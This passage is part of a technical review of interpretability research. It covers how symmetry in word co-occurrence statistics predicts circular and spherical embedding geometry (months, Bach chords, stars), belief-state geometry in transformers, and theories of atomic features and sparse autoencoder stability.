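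M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

If two words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, their entry is 0. If they occur together twice as often, it is 0.67, and if half as often, −0.67. The entries are close to the logarithm of this ratio, but they stay between −2 and 2.

In 2025, Karkada and three other researchers showed that word2vec, a standard algorithm for training word embeddings, approximately searches for vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. An eigenvector of the table is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. If the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly, the best solution keeps only the strongest eigenvectors. Each coordinate of the trained embedding, taken across all words, is an eigenvector multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's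 absolute value.

Now suppose that the months have co-occurrence symmetry, so that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March would then have the same entry as April and June. Let C(d) be the entry for two months that are d months apart. Multiplying the months' part of the table by a wave of frequency k gives, for month m,

Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(m + d)/12) = [Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)] · cos(2πkm/12).

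The sine terms cancel because C(d) equals C(−d). The result is the original wave times the number in square brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number is its eigenvalue. A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, and the two together place the months on a circle. (Frequency 6 has only one wave, which alternates between +1 and −1.) The waves have the frequencies of addition modulo 12, although no one has trained the embedding to add months. The group structure comes only from the symmetry of the text.

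Symmetry doesn't determine how large each circle is. For that, one needs the function C, which Karkada and colleagues call the kernel. In their data it falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months. They measure time so that a year has length 2, and use σ for the time over which the exponential falls by a factor of about 2.7. The kernel also adds up the longer routes around the year, because "January" near "April" could refer to the January before or after. For a cycle of many evenly spaced words, the radius of the circle with frequency n is proportional to

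a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

With σ = 1 (half a year), the many-word formula gives a_1 = √(2/10.87) ≈ 0.43, a_2 = √(2/40.48) ≈ 0.22 and a_3 ≈ 0.15. The exact formula for twelve words gives 0.43, 0.23 and 0.17. For any σ, the many-word formula makes the first circle larger than the second, but less than twice as large.

This order explains why the months look like a flat circle in two dimensions and a saddle in three. The two strongest coordinates are the two waves with frequency 1. The third is a wave with frequency 2, which rises and falls twice a year and bends the circle into the saddle.

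### How closely real text fits

Karkada and colleagues counted how often pairs of words from a 25,000-word vocabulary occurred at most 16 words apart in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. The entries for pairs of months depended mainly on the time between the months, and the exponential kernel fitted well except for the entries that pair a month with itself. Changing those entries by the same amount shifts every eigenvalue equally, so the waves and their order stay the same, but the relative sizes of the circles change.

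The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues. This assumption fails more clearly, because about half of the eigenvalues in the Wikipedia table are negative. Karkada and colleagues prove a version that allows them, as long as the positive and negative parts of the table each have the symmetry. But calculating the circles' sizes with that version requires a kernel computed from the whole vocabulary instead of just the months, so they use the simpler kernel for their predictions. It usually gets the overall scale wrong but appears to get the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves right.

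The months provide only twelve points, so the researchers also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 dates traced the predicted curves.

Historical years, which don't form a cycle, need a separate theorem. For an exponential kernel, the embedding still consists of waves, but the waves have frequencies that depend on σ and don't complete a whole number of cycles. If the years run from −1 to 1 and σ = 1, the first two waves are sin(2.03x) and cos(3.29x), apart from a constant. The first rises over most of the period, while the second rises until the middle year and then falls. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. In the embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020, the measured curves have kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute these to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars, which make those years unlike the others and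 break the symmetry.

These experiments test whether the statistics of real text are symmetric enough. The researchers calculated the embeddings from the table's eigenvectors, without running word2vec. The claim that ordinary training would produce the same embeddings therefore depends on the 2025 result, which is an approximation.

### The same shapes in Gemma

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the predictions extend to a language model by giving Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recording its activations at the last token. The activations for the months again formed a loop in calendar order, and those for the years formed an open curve. The researchers compared these shapes with the predictions by eye.

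Some differences come from the way a language model processes text. Gemma processes years one digit at a time, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other, which the kernel for years does not predict. In a word embedding, a single vector represents "May" as both the month and the verb, which pulls it away from the other months. The researchers left it out when they computed the circle. In Gemma, this distortion persists through all the layers when the input is "May" alone, but fades from layer to layer when the word appears in a sentence about months.

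The researchers also studied the 48 contiguous US states, which are too irregularly spaced for an exact formula. They assumed that co-occurrence falls as the distance between two states grows, chose the kernel's parameters by eye, and calculated the eigenvectors numerically. In Gemma, they set aside one pattern that separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. The strongest remaining patterns vary slowly across the map, as do the strongest predicted ones.

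Other work gives some reason to expect this agreement. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned correlations between pairs of words before more complicated patterns, so a model might build on a geometry that those correlations had already shaped. But no theorem shows how that geometry would persist through the rest of training or through 26 layers.

### Erasing the months' own statistics

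Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes only from sentences that mention two months, which are a tiny part of the training text. In the co-occurrence table, they set all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for words that appear together as often as chance predicts. They then computed an embedding with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

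The number of dimensions is essential here. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could store every detail of the table, including the erased entries. With only 1,000 dimensions, it keeps the strongest patterns across the whole vocabulary. The seasons are one of these patterns, because the use of many other words depends on the time of year. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach".

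Karkada and colleagues turn this explanation into a model. Each word i has a season t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is known, the excess co-occurrence of two words depends only on the difference between their seasons. Waves are therefore eigenvectors again, this time over all the seasonal words. Their eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the erased block stays the same size. With enough seasonal words, erasing the months' own entries has almost no effect.

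Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months in a small table of only those words and the twelve months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore it. The researchers also extended the model to words with other attributes, such as singular or plural, and proved that the seasonal waves remain if these attributes affect co-occurrence independently of the season.

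These results make the derivation more robust, because the circle doesn't depend on a few sentences. They also make the derivation harder to apply to a new concept, because a prediction generally has to account for the whole vocabulary. A researcher who looked only at the months' own entries in the edited table would wrongly predict no circle.

### From cycles to other groups

Storan and colleagues extend the derivation to any finite group. They assume that the words correspond one to one with the elements of the group, and that an entry in the table stays the same when the same group element acts on both words. The entry for words g and h then depends only on g⁻¹ ⋆ h. The proof takes the same step as for the months, with the rule ρ(g ⋆ h) = ρ(g)ρ(h) in place of the formula for the cosine of a sum. The coordinates of the embedding are

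√(λd/n) · ρ(g)_as,

where ρ is an irrep of dimension d, n is the number of words, and a and s select an entry of its matrix. The eigenvalue λ comes from the word counts and can differ between columns of the same irrep. (Complex entries have to be combined into real ones.) Up to scale, these are the same functions that make up the isotypic components in group-trained networks. In those networks, the irreps that appear depend on the training rule and the random start. In an embedding, they depend on the text, and the weakest ones disappear if there are too few dimensions.

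For the months, Storan and colleagues used 17 million words from Wikipedia. Replacing each entry in the table with the average for pairs of months equally far apart explained 87 percent of the variation. Exact symmetry would make the two eigenvalues at each frequency equal. The measured values were 2.17 and 1.59 for frequency 1, and 0.88 and 0.76 for frequency 2, so the circles are somewhat squashed, but the average cosine between predicted and actual positions was still 0.96. To reach that score, the researchers had to discard all but the 16 percent of occurrences of "may" that looked like the month. With all of them included, the cosine was 0.90.

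Music provides a test with a non-commutative group. There are 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords). Transposition raises every note by the same number of semitones, and inversion reflects the notes, turning major triads into minor ones and vice versa. Together, these operations form a group of 24 elements with the same structure as the symmetries of a regular 12-sided polygon.

The researchers counted which chords occur within three steps of each other in 371 Bach chorales. Their table has 300 independent entries, but would have only 19 if transposition and inversion were exact symmetries. Averaging the entries to impose those symmetries still explained 82 percent of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords explained nearly as much. The small number of free values can't explain this result, because another group from music theory also leaves 19 but explained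 only 44 percent.

A stricter symmetry assumption also fit poorly. The most direct generalization of the assumption about months is that co-occurrence behaves like a distance that stays the same whether the group acts from the left or the right. This leaves nine independent values and explained about 44 percent of the variation, so describing the chords required the more general theorem.

The strongest predicted plane is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how musical keys are related. In this plane's irrep, each semitone is a turn of 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbors on the circle. The symmetry requires the major and minor chords to lie on circles of equal size in the same plane, but the angle by which one circle is rotated relative to the other depends on the counts. The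 predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords.

That figure is not fully independent, because Storan and colleagues computed the "actual" embedding from the eigenvectors of the table and the prediction from the same table after averaging. The cosine therefore measures how little the departures from symmetry affect the strongest plane. In a more demanding test on new data, they fitted the symmetric table to only 12 chorales, and it predicted the embedding of held-out chorales with an average cosine of 0.89. Without the symmetry, they needed about 50 chorales to do as well. Lahnala and colleagues had also found the circle of fifths in 2021, in chord embeddings trained on about 89,000 popular songs, before anyone had derived it.

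Storan and colleagues then studied ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on sequences of chords. They averaged its activations for each triad and obtained a cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. They had picked the third layer because its two strongest directions had high isotypic energy in the relevant irrep. More importantly, they estimated the kernel from the dot products of the activations themselves. The result therefore shows that the activations approximately have the symmetry, from which the circle follows by linear algebra, but not that anyone could have predicted the activations from the chords in the training data.

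### A sphere with extra dimensions

In 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked seven large language models which stars and constellations are close to each other in the sky. According to Storan and colleagues, they could decode the positions of 188 objects from the activations and reported that the models represent these objects on a sphere. They also asked whether word statistics could explain the spherical representation.

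Suppose that the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky. The symmetry group then consists of all rotations of the sphere, and spherical harmonics take the place of waves. These are patterns on a sphere, sorted by a whole number ℓ called the degree, with 2ℓ + 1 patterns of each degree. The three patterns of degree 1 are simply the x, y and z coordinates of a point, so they reproduce an ordinary sphere. The five patterns of degree 2 vary faster and include products such as xy. If C(t) is the kernel for two objects whose angle has cosine t, the strength of degree ℓ depends on

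c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, from t = −1 to 1,

where P_ℓ is a standard polynomial (P_1 is t itself, for example). The coordinates of degree ℓ are the harmonics multiplied by √c_ℓ.

The theorem therefore predicts a sphere, plus further dimensions if the kernel has any component beyond degree 1. A probe trained to read the three coordinates would not reveal these extra dimensions. A harmonic of degree 2 has the same value at opposite points of the sphere, so two stars on opposite sides of the sky are in the same place in the five dimensions of degree 2, although they are as far apart as possible in the three dimensions of degree 1.

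Storan and colleagues reanalyzed the published activations and found this structure. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the first four principal components were mostly of degree 1 and the next four mostly of degree 2, followed by degree 3. Degree 1 took up four components instead of three because the first component mainly separated stars from constellations. The best match to the degree-1 harmonics had an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. For degree 2, it was 0.73, compared with 0.17. The sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had decoded was the first part of this longer series of harmonics.

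The activations fit the symmetry less well than these cosines suggest. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects explained about half of the variation in the dot products of their activations. Five of the seven models had harmonics in roughly the predicted order. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline. GPT-OSS-120B had no clear order, and angles explained only 7 percent of the variation.

As with ChordBERT, the kernel came from the activations. The researchers also looked for the same structure in text. Co-occurrence had almost no correlation with the objects' positions (0.01) in the Wikipedia extract they had used for the months, partly because star names such as "Peacock" and "Mimosa" usually mean something else. They then examined 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which objects that are close in the sky tended to occur together. An embedding based on these four books matched the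 degree-1 harmonics with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects.

The researchers selected books by the correlation between M* and the cosine of the angle, which is nearly what c_1 measures, so the selection favored degree 1. Degree 2 is a fairer test because they did not select for it, and the result there was weaker (a cosine of 0.39 against 0.27). Storan and colleagues argue that the books are too short. In simulations with perfectly symmetric statistics, a corpus of this size typically did no better at degree 1, and one 32 to 64 times as large would match the language model.

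The kernel from the books correlated at 0.95 with the kernel from Mistral Large 2. This is the closest the study comes to linking a language model's activations to word counts. But someone who started from general text would have predicted no sphere. To derive the feature properly, a researcher would need to know, before looking at the activations, which texts the model's representation of the sky reflects.

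### Beliefs about a hidden process

Another line of research predicts the activations of transformers directly, but for artificial data. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) generated sequences with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Someone who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can't be certain which state the process is in. The best they can do is keep a list of the probabilities of each state, called the belief state, and update it after every symbol.

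If the current belief is a row of probabilities η and the next symbol is x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. Multiplying by the column of ones **1** adds up the entries, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their processes repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts in the middle gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. It came from either the fixed 1 or the random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The next symbol is therefore the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second symbol is also 1, it must have been the random bit, so the observer knows a 0 comes next.

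With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs produced by all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of this process. They used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs, and the resulting points formed the same fractal.

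A regression can produce a desired shape from unrelated data, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression mapped every point to the center of the triangle.

This prediction requires no measured kernel, because the experimenters know the whole process. The update rule is exact, and an existing theory of optimal prediction establishes which distinctions a perfect predictor must make. But no theorem in this work guarantees that training will produce a near-perfect predictor, or that the transformer will store belief states in a form that a linear map can extract. The experiments supported both hypotheses.

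Evidence that transformers also use such beliefs comes from the interventions by Emneby and colleagues, which worked along the directions found by ridge regression.

A second experiment uses a process with structure that derivations from word counts can miss. In this process, called Random-Random-XOR, two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Any two of the three bits are independent, so no pair of symbols is correlated. Yet the process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

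Shai and colleagues found these belief states too. They had to combine the activations from all layers, because the last layer alone did not preserve the distinctions between the states. The distances between the correct beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in the distances between the transformer's representations of them, while differences in the next-symbol predictions explained only 31 percent. For this process, every entry in the co-occurrence table would be zero, so the theorems about word embeddings would predict no structure.

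## Could derivation reach most features of a language model, and what would follow for interpretability?

The derivations for months, chords and stars cover a tiny part of what a language model represents. How much further derivation could go depends on what researchers want to derive. The most ambitious goal is to derive the full list of features from the task alone, as the theorems about group composition nearly do. A second goal is to derive features from statistics measured in a body of text, as Karkada and colleagues did for the months. A third is to derive only the general form of the features, for example by proving that exactly one correct list exists, and then use an SAE to search for it.

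### Features from the task alone

A group network's task is a multiplication table, and most of the theorems' conclusions follow from the table's symmetry. A language model's task is to predict the next token of a text. Levine explains that training in effect lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human writing and the model's predictions, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A full description of the task would therefore have to include how likely people are to write any given sentence, and much of that depends on facts that could have been different. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and nobody could have derived that feature without knowing that the bridge exists and that people write about it.

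Symmetry reduces how much of this information a researcher needs. If how often two months co-occur depends only on the time between them, seven numbers describe all 78 pairs of months (counting each month paired with itself). A vocabulary of 25,000 words has about 312 million pairs, and for most words, such as "mortgage" or "irony", nobody knows of an operation like "one month later" that leaves their co-occurrences unchanged.

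Many concepts form hierarchies, which have some symmetry. Suppose the co-occurrence of two species in text depended only on how closely they are related, and every branch of the family tree divided in the same way. Swapping neighboring branches would then leave the co-occurrences unchanged, and the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix would be contrasts between branches, such as mammals against birds. But people write far more about dogs than about jackals, so the symmetry in real text would be very rough, and the researcher would still have to supply the tree.

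Behaviors are even harder to derive. Levine points out that refusing a request is a semantic behavior, with no single ground truth for what the network should do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that functions that depend on meaning are generally hard to describe mathematically. Their example is a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by the pixels of a photograph. People needed deep learning for such tasks because they could not write the formulas.

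Even for groups, the theorems don't yet determine the full list of features a network will learn. One of Levine's open problems is to calculate the probability that a network learns each irrep, given its width and the strength of its penalty on large weights. If that is unsolved for a task that fits in a small table, deriving a language model's full list of features from its task is not a realistic goal.

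### Statistics beyond word pairs

The second goal is more realistic, because measured statistics can supply the contingent facts. But the theorems about word embeddings use only counts of word pairs, which omit much of the information a transformer uses. Counts that ignore order are the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Pair counts also don't distinguish the month "May" from the verb "may", and they capture none of the structure of the Random-Random-XOR process, which a transformer learned.

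If the next step were to count groups of three words, nearly all the counts would be zero. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 15.6 trillion ordered triples, more than 5,000 times the number of words in the Wikipedia text that Karkada and colleagues used. A theory of transformers therefore needs statistics that summarize long passages in far fewer numbers.

Some of these statistics would have to describe how the relation between two words changes with their order, their distance and the topic of the passage. Others would have to describe which passages are interchangeable for predicting the rest of the text. Belief states provide exactly that information for an artificial process, but calculating them requires the rules of the process, and nobody has such rules for English. The theory would also have to predict which distinctions a network of limited size learns first and which it never learns,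 because no real network can track them all.

Simon and colleagues list this problem among ten open directions. They note that models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics, and ask what the smallest sufficient set is and whether it differs between models or changes during training. They also ask whether a simple model with a few adjustable parameters could describe a dataset. There is some reason for hope, since word frequencies follow a similar power law in many languages, and researchers have used the same kind of hierarchical model for both text and images.

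Such derivations could be circular, however, because the best available estimate of the complicated statistics of text is a language model. If researchers measured the statistics with one language model and used them to predict the features of another, the prediction would depend on whatever the two models have in common, including their mistakes. The studies of chords and stars already have a mild form of this problem, because they estimated their kernels from the activations to be explained.

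Researchers could plausibly use statistics to derive features for other concepts that vary smoothly, such as quantities, places and colors. To derive most features, they would need a theory of text that does not yet exist.

### Is there one correct list?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, do not try to predict particular features. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true and work out what follows. Their postulate is that the activation for every input x has the form

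f(x) = **A**z(x).

The M columns of the matrix **A** are the feature directions, each of length 1. The list z(x) contains the features' strengths, which are never negative, and at most K features have strength above zero on any input. The directions must also satisfy ‖**A**v‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This condition ensures that two different lists of strengths never produce the same activation, because lists with at most K nonzero entries each can differ in at most 2K places.

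Peng and colleagues then consider any other dictionary that satisfies the same kind of condition and reproduces every activation exactly. They prove that it can't do so with fewer than K active features per input. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K active features on some inputs. If it has the same M and K, it is the same dictionary in a different order. They call the features in this unique dictionary atoms.

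The theorem requires a condition called K-richness. For every set of K features, the activations that use only those features must not fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. With K = 2, for example, they must spread over a plane instead of lying on a few lines.

An example from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, shows why this matters. A network represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE could have six latents, one for each color and shape, with two active on each input. It could also have nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active. If all blue squares have the same activation, both dictionaries are exact, and sparsity favors the one with nine latents. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, the activations for blue squares spread over part of a plane, and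 a single direction can no longer reproduce them. (Strictly, the theorem also requires inputs that are both red and blue.)

No model that reads texts of limited length can satisfy K-richness exactly when K is 2 or more, so the theorem describes an idealized case. For these values of K, every combination of K features needs infinitely many different activations, because any finite set of points fits on a finite number of lines. With 131,072 features and K = 128, there are more than 10^400 combinations.

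For modular addition, the features the theorem identifies differ from the ones the network computes with, because the network adds by combining frequencies. In an embedding of the numbers modulo 113, a dictionary with one direction per number satisfies the postulate and the richness condition with K = 1, so the atoms are the individual numbers. A dictionary that describes the frequencies separately can be smaller, but it needs more than twice as many active features, so the theorem's comparison excludes it. Atoms therefore describe activations using few active features, but they need not be the units the network computes with.

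The same conflict might arise for the months. The derivation from word counts gives waves, but an SAE with one latent per month might be the sparser description. Peng and colleagues suggest that curved shapes are consistent with their theory, because correlations between the strengths of ordinary features can produce such shapes. In their SAEs, small sets of latents reproduced the curved shapes for dates and colors.

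### Three predictions and their tests

The uniqueness theorem is about a dictionary that contains every atom, but an SAE usually has too few latents for that. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs on which the i-th most common atom is active. An SAE with m latents recovers this atom if

p_i ≥ C · (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M),

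where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The sum covers all the atoms that would be left out if the SAE kept only the m most common ones. As the SAE grows, the sum shrinks, and the SAE recovers more of the common atoms.

The proof assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every input, that no atom always accompanies another, and that the atoms' strengths vary smoothly. It also assumes that the SAE may use K latents at a time and that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Another version of the theorem allows hierarchies, in which a "dog" atom is active only when a "pet" atom is.

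The guaranteed number of atoms is small. If the frequencies fall as i^−1.5, it grows as the cube root of m, the number of latents. Up to an unknown constant factor, that is 16 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 51 for one with 131,072. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and report that SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations.

They derive three predictions from the theory and test them on two models that convert a whole text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They train SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

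The first prediction is that many features in a small SAE also appear in every larger one. In one 4,096-direction SAE per model, 72.6 percent of directions (Gemini) and 69.4 percent (Nemotron) had a match in all five larger SAEs, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Comparing latents by when they fired instead gave 59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron.

The second is that SAEs trained on different texts share the features that are common in both. Across pairs of datasets, 26 to 59 percent of directions had a match, including a pair in which one dataset held the texts based on Wikipedia and the other held the rest. For principal components, the figure was at most 15 percent and usually about 1 percent. The SAEs are therefore unlikely to agree only because the datasets have similar overall statistics.

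The third prediction is that a large enough SAE contains both general and specific features. This is surprising because researchers have often seen a general latent in a small SAE split into specific ones in a larger SAE. Peng and colleagues found that, in hierarchies of spelling, geography and species, the best recovery at every level was in one of the two largest SAEs.

In the SAE with 512 latents for the Gemini model, one latent fired generally on words starting with "a", including 96 percent of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24 percent of the "ab" words, because another latent fired on those words instead. With 131,072 latents, the best latent for "a" again fired on 95 percent of them. However, the dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, so the limit on active latents may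 matter more than dictionary size.

### SAEs that disagree

Earlier studies had concluded that SAEs do not find a single correct list of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They tested completeness by adding latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 Small to smaller ones. Some made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had. Others improved it because they added information the smaller SAE had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768.

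They trained a second SAE on the first SAE's 49,152 latent directions to test whether the latents could be divided further. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

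Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no match in any other. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so an interpretable latent won't necessarily appear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a universal list of features.

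The instability may matter less than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different starting weights. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones fired less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents' individual directions differed between SAEs, but together they occupied similar subspaces each time. The directions of derived features can likewise vary within an isotypic component.

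All these studies required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, although Paulo and Belrose applied it to the encoder as well as the decoder:

| Study | Activations | Difference between SAEs | Latents | Average share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Starting weights | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Starting weights | 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Starting weights | 16,384 | About 75% |
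| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Size | 4,096, compared with all larger sizes | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Training texts | 16,384 | 26–59% |

Peng and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this variation. An SAE that is too small recovers the common atoms and uses its other latents for mixtures of atoms, which they call molecules. These mixtures can differ between SAEs. On this account, the latent for Einstein is a molecule, and a larger SAE with enough active latents should separate its parts. In support of this, latents for different prefixes starting with "a" had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents but only 0.008 in the one with 131,072, as if the larger SAE had removed a shared "a" component.

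Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of features that SAEs have in common fell as the SAEs grew. This may still be consistent with the theory, which predicts that the number of shared features grows, because that number can rise while the share falls. A more serious gap is that Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models. As a natural next step, they suggest testing the activations inside language models, where the other studies found the instability.

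The tests also measure only whether different SAEs learn the same features. The theory predicts that many features will persist, but not which ones. Peng and colleagues have to treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, so they can't use the theory to show that those latents are wrong. Different SAEs can also learn the same features even if the network doesn't compute with them, as would happen if every large enough SAE had one latent per number modulo 113.

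### If derivations spread

If researchers could derive features for a few hundred concepts in a language model, they could score a method on that model as they would on a group network, and estimate how often it misses a feature or mixes it with others. But the sample of concepts would be biased, probably toward regular ones such as dates and distances, so a method could do well on these and still fail on others, such as deception.

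Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that SAEs might list every feature in a model, which could allow researchers to check that the model will never lie. A partial list of derived features could prove that an SAE's list is incomplete, if the SAE missed any of them, but it could not prove that the SAE's list is complete, even if the SAE found them all.

Theory could help researchers design methods even without such a list. Another of Levine's open problems is to determine when an SAE's training objective favors the true directions and when it favors merging features that occur together. The answer should depend on how similar the directions are, how many features are active, how often they occur together and how much data there is. If a theorem settled this, researchers could estimate these quantities for a network and judge whether an SAE suits it before training one. The results of Peng and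 colleagues already suggest that researchers should pay as much attention to the number of active latents as to the size of the dictionary.

Simon and 13 colleagues want to develop this kind of theory, which they call "learning mechanics". Among them are Kunin, Karkada and Michaud, who worked on several of the results about group networks, word embeddings and SAEs. They want to derive quantitative predictions from the equations of training and to state explicitly where the theory fails. The theory would mostly describe aggregate quantities, such as a network's loss as a function of its size. One existing success is a theory of how training changes with a network's width, which lets engineers choose the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one.

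They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics could give interpretability precise statements of its common assumptions, including that features are directions and that only a few are active at once, and show when those assumptions hold. It could also explain why a mechanism forms during training. In return, interpretability gives theorists findings to explain. One of their examples is the frequencies in modular addition, which researchers found in trained networks before Morwani and colleagues derived them.

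A skeptic could object that theorists understand only very simple networks. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of large language models will take considerable time, but they argue that theories of small parts are already useful. They expect learning mechanics to solve their ten open directions within the next decade, including a formal definition of a feature. But most of the successes they describe concern aggregate quantities, which is weak evidence that theory will soon predict individual features. They also say that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, so even if it succeeds, researchers will need other ways to find out what a feature represents.

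### If they do not

Without derived features, researchers can still test what an explanation implies about a model's behavior, for example by using it to predict the output on new inputs before running the model. The pizza algorithm passes this kind of test because it predicts which sums a network with one circle will get wrong. But an explanation can predict well on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones, which are often the most important for safety.

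Interventions test whether a feature affects the output. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents without knowing the true features. Such tests cannot reveal features that the interpretability method missed.

Compact proofs avoid this problem because a wrong explanation can't make them overstate a network's accuracy. But the evidence so far comes from very small networks, and even there the results were mixed. A proof also needs a precise statement of the correct behavior, which is much harder to write for honesty than for multiplication.

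Researchers can also judge a method by whether it helps with a practical problem. How much this test should count is part of a wider disagreement about the purpose of interpretability. Simon and colleagues say the field has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific explanation of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases.

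*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network. One of its two main arguments is that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is actually happening.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why the interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems it considers critical for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for the real problem. Nanda also recommends "method minimalism", starting with simple methods such as prompting or probing and developing new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they should limit the time they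 spend and check the result on a proxy task.

Nanda's change of mind is notable because he led the first detailed analysis of modular addition. Wiblin, who interviewed him, sums up his view by saying that the most ambitious vision for interpretability is "probably dead". Nanda doubts that researchers can overcome the technical and practical barriers before competition pushes companies to deploy AI systems at least as capable as people.

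The two camps would use derived features differently. The ambitious camp would treat a group network as a minimum test, because researchers who want to understand language models fully should be able to explain how a small network multiplies permutations. Studying one is a poor proxy task for the pragmatic camp, since nothing important depends on the network's answers. But experiments on group networks support method minimalism, because a standard matrix calculation was enough to separate the frequencies in the last layer of Rangamani's network.

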